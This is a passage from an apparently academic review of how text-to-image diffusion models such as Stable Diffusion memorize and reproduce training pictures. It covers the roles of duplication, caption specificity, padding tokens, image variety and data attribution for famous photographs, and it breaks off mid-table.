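Of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. Most of the rest were other art or graphics. These categories do not separate famous photographs from obscure ones, so Korda's portrait of Guevara would have been counted with all the other photographs of people. The best-known recovered picture is the Wikipedia profile picture of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, which few people would call iconic.

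Other published examples are similar. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) lists captions that reliably lead to copies, including "Mothers influence on her young hippo" and "Talks on the Precepts and Buddhist Ethics". Many others are headlines about film and television casting. The list also includes the German caption about new *Rambo* and *Rocky* films that turned up in the audit of LAION-2B. The pictures with these captions were probably repeated because many web pages carried the same headline and illustration. Hardly anyone would remember them, so a picture clearly doesn't have to be famous for a model to memorize it.

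Famous paintings do appear in another early study, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). Somepalli, Singla and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from a LAION subset of 12 million pictures and generated one picture from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also looked for partial copies, such as an object or background that appears in a training picture. SSCD, the copy-detection network described earlier, gave about 170 outputs (1.88%) a score above 0.5 against some picture in the subset. The subset made up less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed many copies.

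The training pictures behind these close matches had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random picture. Repetition evidently makes copying more likely, but a threefold difference is modest. For outputs in general, the nearest training picture had only 3.1 copies, although most of those outputs were not copies of anything.

None of the outputs matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt. However, some captions contained a phrase that triggered a different picture. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the outputs showed the same sofa, presumably because a shop displayed its prints above that sofa in many product pictures.

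Somepalli and colleagues found something similar with Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa*. They started with a prompt containing the title and the artist's name, then removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. The outputs still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. They also prompted with the titles and artists of paintings by about 20 artists and often got recognisable versions, some much closer than others. One was Munch's *The Scream*, which was missing from the 12 million pictures they searched but present in a larger set used for training.

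The *Great Wave* result is the best evidence in these studies that a famous picture can shape outputs when the prompt doesn't name it. However, the result comes from a few selected examples, and there is no count of how often the effect occurs. "Painting" and "wave" also describe the work, and Hokusai's may be the most common painting of a wave on the web. Testing an ordinary seascape with as many copies would help separate the effect of fame from that of repetition.

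### Exact copies and templates

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) introduced a way to search with much less computation. When a network has memorized a picture, its caption often produces a clear version after a single step of noise removal, while other prompts produce only a blur. Webster took the 2 million most repeated pictures from the LAION-2B audit, scored each caption with one run of the network, and examined the 30,000 that scored best more closely.

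Webster found three kinds of copy. An exact copy matches the picture originally paired with the caption. A retrieved copy matches a different training picture, which Webster had to find by searching the whole dataset. A template copy repeats most of a picture while one region varies, as when a shop shows the same furnished room with carpets of different colours.

| Model | Training data deduplicated? | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
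|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The counts are not directly comparable across models. For DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney, Webster reused captions that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1, and tried only about 100 of them on Midjourney, by hand. Webster also writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, although the results table lists four. Even so, it is fairly clear that exact copies became rare in models trained on deduplicated data, while template copies declined less. Deduplication programs tend to leave templates in, because a room with a red carpet and the same room with a blue one can count as different pictures.

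Webster concludes that heavy duplication seems necessary for memorization but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary fits Stable Diffusion well, but it is too strong as a general rule, given the three unique pictures recovered from Imagen. Webster also compared the pictures that the model copied exactly with other heavily repeated pictures that it had not memorized. Duplicates of the memorized pictures shared the same caption much more often. This could explain a good deal about how models reproduce icons, whose captions vary widely.

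Templates also show that models can reproduce repeated pictures that aren't famous. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) took 108 ordinary product phrases, such as "area rug", from online shops and added simple descriptions such as "Floral" or "blue". They used no training captions. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 of the phrases produced at least one recognisable shop picture, and they found 67 such templates in total. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled clothes for a shop.

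They then searched logs of real users' prompts for the same phrases and tested 35 of the shortest, of which 15 produced a template. The sample is small, and they had chosen prompts likely to work. Still, someone who asks for a T-shirt is not asking for a particular fashion model's face, so the original picture can influence the output even when the prompt neither names nor describes it. There is no comparable result for the news photographs so far.

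### How a copy forms during generation

The network's prediction of the noise also implies an estimate of the finished picture, since removing the predicted noise leaves whatever lies underneath. With guidance, the program obtains two such estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without it. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, trace how these two estimates can arrive at a training picture:

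1. At the first step, the input is pure static. If the training loss for a caption and its picture is low enough, the estimate made with that caption is already close to the picture. The estimate made without it is close to the average of all training pictures, because the network has nothing else to go on.
2. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. With a guidance scale of g, the result is roughly:

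   guided estimate ≈ average + g × (training picture − average)

At a scale (g) of 7.5, the program pushes its estimate 7.5 times as far from the average as the training picture is. It mixes this estimate into the input for the next step. That input contains traces of the training picture even when the network predicts without the prompt, so the unprompted estimate can also shift towards the picture. At the last step, the remaining error is the error of the prompted estimate plus (g − 1) times the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates. The output is a copy if both estimates end up close enough to the training picture.

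The mathematics assumes that the network makes the best possible predictions, which a real network only approximates. Kim and colleagues checked the mathematics on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 of Webster's captions and their pictures, generating 20 outputs for each. They counted a caption as memorized if at least one output scored above 0.7 on SSCD, and 135 captions qualified. For these, the prompted estimate was closer to the training picture from the first step and improved quickly over the next few steps. For the other 311, the typical error grew.

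This account suggests why consistent captions matter. When the input is pure static, the network minimises squared error by predicting the average of all the pictures that go with the caption. If a caption appears 100 times in the data, 90 of them with the same photograph, that photograph makes up nine-tenths of the best first estimate. If the photograph accounts for only 10 of the 100, it is a faint part of a blurred average, and guidance pushes the output towards whatever the 100 pictures have in common.

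A real text encoder also connects similar captions, so these calculations are only approximate. But *Migrant Mother*, with its everyday words and varied captions, may well be an example of the second case. The hippo headline probably appeared almost always with the same picture, so far fewer copies could have been enough for the model to memorize that picture.

Guidance makes copying more likely but doesn't cause all of it. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) found in *You Don't Need All That Attention* that lower guidance scales reduced copying but also made picture quality somewhat worse. At a scale of 1, outputs for memorized prompts still had an average SSCD similarity of 0.57 to the training pictures. The network had therefore learned these pictures well enough to come close to them without guidance amplifying the prompt's effect.

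### Why Stable Diffusion 2 makes fewer exact copies

Stable Diffusion 2 produces fewer exact copies than Stable Diffusion 1, and the usual explanation is deduplication. According to Webster, the developers of version 2 removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of how a picture looks. But they also replaced the text encoder, and Kim and No argue that this change accounts for most of the drop.

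Their argument concerns how the encoder handles short prompts. Its input is always 77 tokens, which are words, word fragments or special markers. The input consists of a start marker, the prompt, an end marker and padding to fill any remaining places. CLIP's developers trained the encoder by comparing pictures only with the end marker's embedding, so that embedding came to summarise the whole text. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses more end markers as padding, so a short caption gives the image network dozens of nearly identical summaries along with the embeddings of the individual words. All previously reported memorized prompts were shorter than 40 tokens, leaving room for more than 30 of these repeats.

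To test the idea, Kim and No needed captions that reliably produced copies. Many of the 500 on Webster's list do so only with certain starting noise, or lead to damaged or unrelated pictures. Kim and No kept the 86 that Webster had labelled as exact copies. They added 372 from MemBench, a larger collection of memorized prompts, after checking that each reproduced a single training picture from 10 different noise patterns with an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5. This gave them 458 prompts.

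They then altered parts of the encoded prompt and compared the new output with the output from the full prompt. For these prompts, the original output was a near-copy of a training picture, so a low similarity means that the new output no longer copies that picture.

| Change to the encoded prompt | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| Blank out the end marker | 0.95 |
| Blank out the prompt's words | 0.42 |
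| Blank out the padding | 0.07 |
| Keep only the start marker and the words | 0.04 |
| Fill the padding with exclamation marks | 0.14 |
| Fill it with exclamation marks and blank out the end marker | 0.08 |

Blanking out the end marker alone barely reduces copying, because the padding contains so many near-copies of that marker. Blanking out all the padding stops the copying but often damages the picture too, so that result is hard to interpret. Using exclamation marks as padding gives better evidence, because it removed most of the copying while the outputs still matched the prompts and looked about as good as before. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 already pads with exclamation marks.

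In a later study, *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) spread the network's attention more evenly across the prompt, doubled the contribution of the prompt's words, and cut the contribution of most of the padding to a tenth. Copying fell in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, even with the words strengthened. This agrees with Kim and No's finding that the words' own embeddings contribute little to copying.

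Zhao and colleagues, however, found that memorized prompts also draw unusually strong attention to several other positions, which differ from prompt to prompt and often outweigh the end marker. For template copies, the end marker received no more attention than in ordinary prompts. But they measured template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and exact copies in 1.4, which uses a different text encoder, and that may explain some of the difference.

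Kim and No show convincingly that the trained version 1.4 relies on its padding to make exact copies. They also conclude that the padding, rather than deduplication, is the main reason version 2.1 copies less, but they made all their changes at generation time, to a network trained with repeated end markers. A network trained from the start with exclamation marks might have learned to retrieve the same pictures through the end marker or the words. OpenAI's comparison for DALL-E 2, in which only the deduplication differed, shows that removing duplicates can greatly reduce copying by itself.

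Both changes probably contributed, but no one has measured how much each did. That would require training four models, one for each combination of padding type and training data with or without duplicates. The answer affects what to expect for icons. If deduplication accounted for most of the effect, models could still memorize the versions of an icon that remain after it. If the padding did, a model could see thousands of identical copies and still be much less likely to reproduce them.

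The fall may also be smaller than counts of exact copies suggest. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) covers 1,576 outputs from Stable Diffusion 2, made with captions that earlier researchers had listed as memorized. Only 40 closely resembled the picture matched to their caption, but 1,184 closely resembled some picture on the list of candidates. Checking each output only against its own caption's picture would have missed 97% of the copies.

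### What these tests can miss

All of these methods require some idea of where to look. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier searches depended on help such as known prompts, training captions or access to the training pictures. Even Yarkoni and colleagues relied on their knowledge of online shops. This is a reasonable way to find copies, but it reveals little about how often they appear in everyday use. A test based on web captions may also never include the title someone would type to get *Tank Man*.

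Most of the tests also count only near-copies. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama", they got a recognisable Obama, but its distance from the nearest training picture was more than 0.3, so it did not count. The tests can therefore show that a model has stored a particular picture, but they cannot rule out weaker influence. This is a large omission for icons, which cartoonists and advertisers mostly imitate rather than copy.

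Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, because Webster's list gives researchers known captions and pictures for it. Later models lack an equally good list. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports that verified examples remain limited for SDXL, a larger successor, so the researchers had to induce copying by training the model further on 51 of Webster's pictures.

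Zhao and colleagues tried all 500 of Webster's prompts on Stable Diffusion 3. Only 39 led to an SSCD similarity above 0.3, a lower threshold than the usual 0.5 or 0.7. This suggests that the model copies the pictures linked to those prompts much less than earlier models did. However, the list was built for those earlier models, and Stable Diffusion 3 has different training data, new captions and a different kind of network. It may have memorized other pictures that nobody has looked for.

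There is even less evidence on FLUX, another widely used family of models. Yarkoni and colleagues took product phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on FLUX Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1. All three still produced some template copies, though fewer than the older models. Yarkoni and colleagues give examples but no rates. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a shop's picture of a beach towel, but its image still included a person in the same distinctive pose.

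## Experiments that vary repetition, variety and captions

Memorization tests check a finished model for pictures it copied. They can't easily separate the possible causes of copying, because a picture that appears on thousands of web pages often has the same caption on many of them. To separate the effects of repetition and captions, researchers have to change the number of copies while keeping the captions the same, or the reverse. Training a large model from scratch for each comparison would cost too much, so they mostly use fine-tuning, training an existing model further on a small set of pictures.

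### The same pictures with different captions

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*. They already had some evidence that repeating a picture in the training data is not enough to make a model reproduce it. They had found about 50 pictures with at least 250 copies each in their subset of LAION, and had prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each picture's copies. The model closely reproduced some of these pictures, but only ones whose copies had similar captions.

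Removing duplicates did not end copying either. In a test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a random sample of 100,000 user-written prompts, about 1.2% of the outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. The prompt "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm" produced a close match to a picture of orchids. Some of the other matches were false alarms caused by plain textures.

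They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on either 10,000 pictures from LAION or Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten categories. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with 16 pictures per step. They then generated 4,000 pictures using the training captions and measured how closely each one resembled its nearest training picture. Most outputs copy nothing and would dominate an average, so they reported the 95th percentile, the similarity that only 5% of outputs exceed.

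They compared three kinds of training data. In one, no picture was repeated. In the other two, some pictures came up five times as often as the rest, either always with the same caption or with varying captions. They also trained models with 20 extra machine-written captions for every picture, choosing one at random each time. For the LAION pictures, the similarity scores were:

| Training data | Usual captions | 20 extra captions per picture |
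|---|---|---|
| No repeated pictures | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Repeated, captions vary | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Repeated, same caption | 0.663 | 0.470 |

The two values of 0.470 come from the same run, because the two kinds of repetition are identical once every picture has many captions. Extra captions seem to affect the score far more than repetition does, since they lowered it by about 0.2, while repeating pictures with the same caption raised it by 0.025.

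However, the experiment was not a fair test of repetition. At 16 pictures per step, 100,000 steps make 1.6 million training examples, so the network trained on each of the 10,000 pictures about 160 times even when none was "repeated". Further repetition could not add much. With 21 captions per picture, each picture appeared with any one caption only about eight times. The results are therefore good evidence that varied captions reduce copying, but they are little help in comparing one copy with a hundred.

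Somepalli and colleagues also tried other amounts of repetition. When the repeated pictures kept the same caption, copying generally increased with repetition, although with the LAION pictures it peaked when they were repeated at ten times the normal rate and then fell. They report that copying decreased with repetition when the captions varied, but their appendix describes a general increase. The difference between the same-caption and varied-caption results is therefore better evidence than the reported decrease.

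Less detailed LAION pictures were also more likely to be copied, with a correlation of about −0.3 between complexity and similarity. A two-tone poster of Korda's portrait might therefore be easier to memorize than a photograph of a crowded street, though nobody has tested this with icons.

### Why a caption can work as a key

Somepalli and colleagues describe a highly specific caption as a key that retrieves a particular picture from the model. To test this, they fine-tuned models on the same Imagenette photographs with four kinds of caption:

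- the same words, "An image", for every photograph
- the name of the category, as in "An image of" followed by the object
- a machine-written description of each photograph
- six random words or word fragments, different for each photograph

Copying was lowest with the single shared caption and highest with the descriptions. This fits the explanation of copying in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, since a caption shared by thousands of photographs leads only to a blurred first estimate of the image.

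The random captions were just as distinctive as the descriptions but led to less copying. Somepalli and colleagues had left the text encoder unchanged during fine-tuning, and it may have given the random captions embeddings that the image network could not easily tell apart. When they trained the encoder as well, copying increased for every kind of caption, especially the descriptions and the random captions.

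Changing the prompt after training also reduced copying. For the model trained on repeated pictures with identical captions, adding or replacing random words in the prompt lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.555. The network had not changed, so it must still have been able to make the copies. A model could likewise have learned *Tank Man* well and still fail to produce it from a title that rarely appeared beside it in training.

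Making captions less specific has a similar effect. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that this reduced a replication score from 0.662 to 0.449, with almost no change in a standard measure of image quality. A caption therefore fails as a key to a picture if the picture has many captions, or if many pictures share that caption. *Migrant Mother* probably has both problems, because its captions vary and its title is an everyday phrase.

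### Words that belong mostly to one painting

Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) object in *Memory Triggers* that Stable Diffusion had already been trained on LAION, so fine-tuning it on LAION pictures could strengthen existing memorization. Somepalli and colleagues had partly answered this by also measuring the model's copying before fine-tuning. The score was much lower then, so most of the copying they measured afterward came from the fine-tuning. Still, earlier exposure may have made the pictures easier to memorize.

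Naseh and colleagues instead studied words that recur in otherwise different captions. They collected about 70,000 pictures from LAION-400M whose captions mention Van Gogh, and grouped the pictures that looked alike. In the largest group, which had roughly 3,000 pictures, most captions included "starry" and "night". They generated 500 pictures for each of several prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and counted those whose CLIP similarity to the original painting was above 0.83.

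For the prompt "Van Gogh starry night", 64.6% of the outputs passed the CLIP cut-off. For "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination", 35.6% passed, although the prompt doesn't mention Van Gogh. These percentages are rough, because Naseh and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand and CLIP is better at measuring content than detecting copies. But the result supports Cetinic's point that the words "starry night" can evoke the painting by themselves.

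Naseh and colleagues also compared two other paintings, both by Van Gogh, which nearly holds the number of copies fixed. In the group for his almond blossom painting, 1,764 captions contained the word "almond", and in the group for his sunflowers, 1,549 contained "sunflowers". But his work made up about 52% of all pictures captioned with both "almond" and "blossoming", and only about 2% of those captioned with "sunflowers". A prompt with "almond" and "blossoming" produced pictures resembling his painting even when it didn't name him, whereas they argue that "sunflowers" may not evoke his style unless the prompt names him.

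How often a title appears with a picture may matter less than how often the same words appear with something else. Two paintings by one very famous artist can't establish a rule, but this explanation fits the controlled caption experiments well.

The same can happen with an object that no caption mentions. Naseh and colleagues checked about 1,000 training pictures captioned with the word "astronaut" and found an American flag in 10% of them, even where the captions mentioned neither the country nor a flag. They then generated 500 pictures for each of four astronaut prompts, none of which asked for an American flag. The flag appeared in 24% to 97.8% of the pictures, depending on the prompt, and most often for an astronaut in a Russian spacesuit.

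If this result is right, the flag's influence is clearly outsized compared with its share of the relevant training pictures. But Naseh and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to improve picture quality. Those pictures may have contained many flags, so the original training data may not explain the increase. An astronaut with a flag is also closer to a generic icon than a discrete one, since thousands of photographs show that scene.

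### How many pictures a model needs

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the imitation threshold, which is the number of training pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, that a model needs before its outputs are recognisable. The ideal experiment would train one model with 100 pictures of a person, another with 200, and so on, with everything else unchanged. The paper estimates that this would cost about $10 million for a single person with 100,000 pictures, even with an efficient search.

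They therefore compared different people within the same model. If one politician has 50 pictures in the training data and another has 500, the second can stand in for what would have happened with more pictures of the first. They collected 400 names for each of four groups (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists) and followed these steps:

1. They searched the training data for captions containing each name, then used face or style recognition to discard pictures that did not show the person or the artist's work. On average, only 60% of the pictures passed.
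2. They generated 1,000 pictures for each name, using five prompts such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name.
3. They scored the similarity in face or style between these outputs and the ten closest training pictures.
4. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a statistical program to find the first point at which the average score jumped.

The thresholds ranged from about 200 to 630 pictures:

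| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

People mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated outputs for 40 celebrities, and their judgements of whether the imitation succeeded matched the threshold 82.5% of the time. One art expert judged 20 styles and agreed with it 95% of the time.

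The thresholds in the table are less certain than their exact numbers imply, and the evidence only supports a rough figure of a few hundred pictures. The threshold for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 varied by about 85 pictures in either direction when the researchers repeated the estimate with different subsets of names. An earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), reported a threshold of 112 for classical artists in the same model, about a third of the later figure.

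One of the method's three assumptions is that people or artists with equally many pictures are equally easy to imitate. To check this, Verma and colleagues compared names whose picture counts differed by fewer than ten, and found an average difference in score of almost zero. But positive and negative differences cancel in an average, so individual pairs could still differ a lot.

The study also assumes that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the quality of the imitation. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who had become prominent after its training, using between 50 and 800 pictures of each, mixed with 10,000 random LAION pictures. The average score rose from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.34 with 800. The researchers had estimated a threshold of 234 pictures for politicians in the original model,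 and politicians above it also averaged 0.26, so they put the threshold in the fine-tuning test at 250.

That is very close, and it is the best evidence for the method. However, the scores rose gradually, so the figure of 250 depends on using 0.26 as the threshold for success. Also, 250 pictures of a politician made up about one in fifty of the fine-tuning examples, while 234 pictures are about one in ten million of the English LAION set. Either the number of pictures matters far more than their share of the data, or the close agreement is partly luck.

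The remaining assumption is that every picture of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 400 pictures for each of five politicians, and the scores barely varied. This shows that large random samples are interchangeable, but individual pictures could still contribute unequally. According to the 2024 version, people whose pictures were mostly close-ups were easier to imitate than people who usually appeared in groups. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, had 706 pictures in the data but was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her poorly.

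Different names for the same person can also distort the counts. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model imitated her well. Another 12,177 turned up under "Thandie Newton", a spelling that the text encoder treats as nearly identical. Pictures of an icon under one title may not help the model as much with another title, because titles such as "Tank Man" and "Unknown Protester" have no words in common.

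These thresholds make the failure with *Migrant Mother* harder to explain by the number of copies alone. By the earlier rough estimate, an average icon would have about 4,200 copies in LAION-5B. If those were spread evenly, about 1,700 would be in the English part, and if half of the English captions included the title, about 850 copies would carry it, which is more than any threshold in the table. But the thresholds apply to names of people and artists, most of which refer to one person, while "migrant mother" usually doesn't refer to Lange's photograph.

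### When one subject crowds out another

Verma and colleagues counted pictures without measuring how varied they were, so their counts treat 300 pictures of a person, which are usually different photographs, the same as 300 nearly identical copies of an icon. Jeong and Lee (2025) manipulated image variety directly in *Dominant vs. Dominated*.

Jeong and Lee had noticed that the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" repeatedly produced pictures of the Bavarian castle and hardly ever a coaster. Photographs of the castle in LAION look much alike, with white walls and pointed towers in front of mountains, while coasters come in many shapes, colours and materials. They suspected that a subject with little variety in its training pictures tends to crowd out a more varied one.

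To measure this, they had a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, answer five yes-or-no questions about each subject. For the castle, one question was whether any part of it was visible. The dominance score is:

score = C₁ × (5 − C₂) ÷ 25 × 100

Here C₁ is the number of "yes" answers for the subject expected to dominate, and C₂ is the number for the other subject. If a picture gets five "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster, its score is 5 × (5 − 1) ÷ 25 × 100 = 80. The score is 0 if both subjects get five, and 100 if the castle gets five and the coaster none.

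Jeong and Lee counted a score above 36 as dominance. They chose this cut-off because three-quarters of the scores for a comparison set of ordinary two-subject prompts fell at or below it. The cut-off is fairly low. A picture with five "yes" answers for the castle and three for the coaster scores 40, so it counts as dominance even though most of the answers for the coaster are "yes".

They then built a benchmark of 300 prompts that pair an artist, landmark or fictional character with an everyday object. They took the prompts from LAION captions and kept those for which at least seven of ten pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored above 36. The average score was above the cut-off for 85.33% of the prompts with SDXL, a newer model, and for 67.33% with PixArt, another newer, openly released model.

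These shares show that the problem also occurs in models other than Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not how common it is, because Jeong and Lee had selected the prompts for dominance on that model. They made a second set of 300 prompts from the same subjects and objects without selecting for dominance. In that set, 92.67% of the prompts reached the cut-off with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50.67% with version 2.1, compared with 100% and 70% on the benchmark. They give no figures on unselected prompts for SDXL or PixArt. The prompts in both sets pair famous subjects with objects like mugs and tote bags. Shop pictures of such merchandise may show little more than the printed design, so dominance might be less common in other prompts.

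### Five sets of 120 pictures

The benchmark can't show that lack of variety causes dominance, because famous landmarks differ from coasters in many other ways. So Jeong and Lee fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on pictures of Neuschwanstein Castle, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum. They replaced the names with "sks castle", "sks mountain" and "sks arena", because "sks" has little meaning of its own.

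For each landmark, they made five sets of 120 pictures. The sets ranged from very similar pictures to more varied ones, as measured by CLIP, and a second image-comparison model gave the same order. They trained a separate model on each set and tested it with 100 prompts that combined the landmark with another subject, such as "A sks castle with a fountain nearby". Half of the prompts mentioned the other subject first.

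The new subject crowded out the other one more often when the training pictures were more alike. For the mountain, the average score was 29.93 points higher with the most uniform set than with the most varied one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 7.29 points higher in version 2.1. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of landmark and model, all except the arena in version 2.1. Jeong and Lee found the same pattern with the cartoon Minions and with Van Gogh's style, and a different vision-language model gave similar results for the landmarks.

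This is good evidence that variety matters even when the number of pictures stays the same. The main weakness is that a captioning model wrote a new caption for each picture. More similar pictures probably received more similar captions, so some of the effect could come from the captions rather than the pictures. Giving every set the same captions would help separate the two effects.

Dominance also seems to differ from memorization. Cross-attention is split into parallel parts called heads. Jeong and Lee could stop the copying for 388 of 500 memorized prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by nearly switching off a single head. The same change reduced dominance for only 136 of the 300 benchmark prompts, and for 36 in version 2.1. A famous subject can therefore take over a picture without the model copying any particular photograph of it, and a search for near-copies would miss this.

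### What fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning can show that a factor makes a difference, but it is a poor guide to how large that difference would be in full training. Jeong and Lee trained their models on each of 120 pictures 100 times, and Somepalli and colleagues trained theirs on each picture about 160 times. In full training, a model trains far fewer times on a picture that occurs once in a collection of billions. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training can weaken what the model learned from those pictures.

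In fine-tuning, there is also much less competition between pictures for the same words. Hardly any other pictures have "sks castle" in their captions, but during full training "migrant" and "mother" would keep appearing in captions for other photographs, before and after each copy of Lange's. None of these studies included this competition. A fine-tuning experiment could do so by giving one picture an everyday title and another an invented one, then mixing in thousands of pictures whose captions use the everyday words.

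### What this means for icons

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a famous news photograph, so applying their results to icons is an inference. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 copies of Korda's portrait of Che Guevara and another has 1,000 different photographs of him. A model trained on the copies would probably learn the beret and the distant gaze as part of what "Che Guevara" means, while one trained on the different photographs should be better able to generate him in other clothes and poses.

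A famous picture could therefore strongly influence a model, because its copies are nearly all alike. But this similarity should only help if the model has firmly connected the picture with words someone might type. A title made of common words weakens that connection, and so does a title that web pages seldom use. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic examined a related idea, text uniqueness, using their much larger set of titles.

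This would explain why "Migrant Mother" failed in van Noord and Garcia's test, and why a description with Guevara's name worked better than the title *Guerrillero heroico*, which is distinctive but probably appears in few captions. But these results helped suggest the explanation, so they can't also confirm it.

Deduplication would change the balance again because it leaves fewer, more varied pictures of an icon. Based on Jeong and Lee's evidence, the icon should then crowd out other subjects less, and the model should be less likely to copy a picture of it exactly.

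This explanation applies whether or not the picture is famous. A product photograph with as many near-identical copies as a famous picture, and an equally distinctive name, should have just as much influence when someone types that name. Fame may still matter indirectly, by giving a picture more copies and more pages that use its title, but these experiments give no reason to expect any further effect.

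## Tracing generated images back to 26 famous photographs

The fine-tuning experiments used castles, politicians and web pictures. Van Noord and Garcia ran the first direct test on famous photographs, using their set of 26. Besides measuring similarity and asking viewers, they used data attribution, which estimates which training pictures most influenced a generated picture. In principle, attribution is the most direct of the three methods for testing influence, because a generated picture can resemble a photograph that had no part in producing it.

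The researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 three prompts for each photograph: its name, "A photograph of" followed by the name, and a description. They kept all 7,800 outputs, 50 for each prompt and model, instead of choosing the best. For version 3.5 they also used a negative prompt, which lists things for the model to avoid. This prompt, "lowres, low quality, worst quality", may have steered the outputs away from the grain of old press photographs.

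The descriptions vary in how much they help. The one for Korda's portrait includes Che Guevara's name, while the one for *Alan Kurdi* mentions only a two-year-old boy lying dead on the beach. The description of *Migrant Mother* leaves out the distracting word "migrant". Steve McCurry's *Afghan Girl* is described as an Afghan refugee in Pakistan, without saying that she is a girl. If a description works better than the photograph's name, the cause could be the extra detail, the addition of a person's name, or the removal of a distracting word.

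### How the attribution detector learns

The most direct way to measure a photograph's influence would be to train the model again without it and compare the outputs. This would cost far too much for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, so van Noord and Garcia used a detector developed by Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. Wang and colleagues had no list of the pictures that truly influenced any output, so they created cases where they knew part of the answer:

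1. They fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion on one new picture of an object, or on a few pictures in one style. This took about six minutes. An invented word in the caption stood for the new object or style.
2. They used the fine-tuned copy to generate pictures from prompts containing that word. If the new picture showed a cat, a prompt might ask for the same cat grooming itself, or for a watercolour of it.
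3. They repeated this for more than 18,000 models and generated over four million pictures.
4. They added a small trainable layer to an existing image encoder, such as CLIP. The training moved each generated picture's embedding closer to that of the picture behind it, and away from those of other pictures.

They then mixed the added pictures with a million others from LAION. For kinds of object that were new to the detector, the version built on CLIP ranked the right picture in the top ten 74.5% of the time when the prompts described ordinary scenes, and 44.5% of the time when they asked for another medium, such as a watercolour. The figures for CLIP without the extra layer were 64.4% and 28.5%.

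The detector also has to turn similarities into scores. If s is a database picture's similarity to the output, and s_max is the highest similarity of any picture in the database, the calculation is:

weight = exp((s − s_max) ÷ τ) − λ, or 0 if the result is negative

score = weight ÷ sum of all the weights

Wang and colleagues fitted τ and λ to the cases where they knew which picture they had added. A small τ exaggerates differences in similarity, and λ cuts weak matches to zero. Because of the division, the scores for each output sum to 100% across the whole database, so one picture's score can rise only if others fall. Van Noord and Garcia describe a score as the probability that a database picture influenced the output, but it is a share of the total rather than a separate probability for each picture.

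Van Noord and Garcia built their database from one million pictures drawn at random from LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and added one copy of each of the 26 photographs. One copy in a million is realistic for an average icon, which accounts for about one in 1.4 million pictures in LAION-5B by the earlier rough estimate. It is too low for the moon photograph, which would have about four copies per million pictures.

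### The scores

Van Noord and Garcia ran the detector only on the 3,900 outputs from Stable Diffusion 3.5. They averaged each photograph's score over the 50 outputs for a prompt, and counted the photograph as influential if the average reached 1%. Eight of the 26 passed when the prompt was the name, eight when it was "A photograph of" the name, and 18 when it was the description. These are some of the scores, in percent:

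| Photograph | Name | "A photograph of" the name | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raising the flag on Iwo Jima* | 32.6 | 60.0 | 50.7 |
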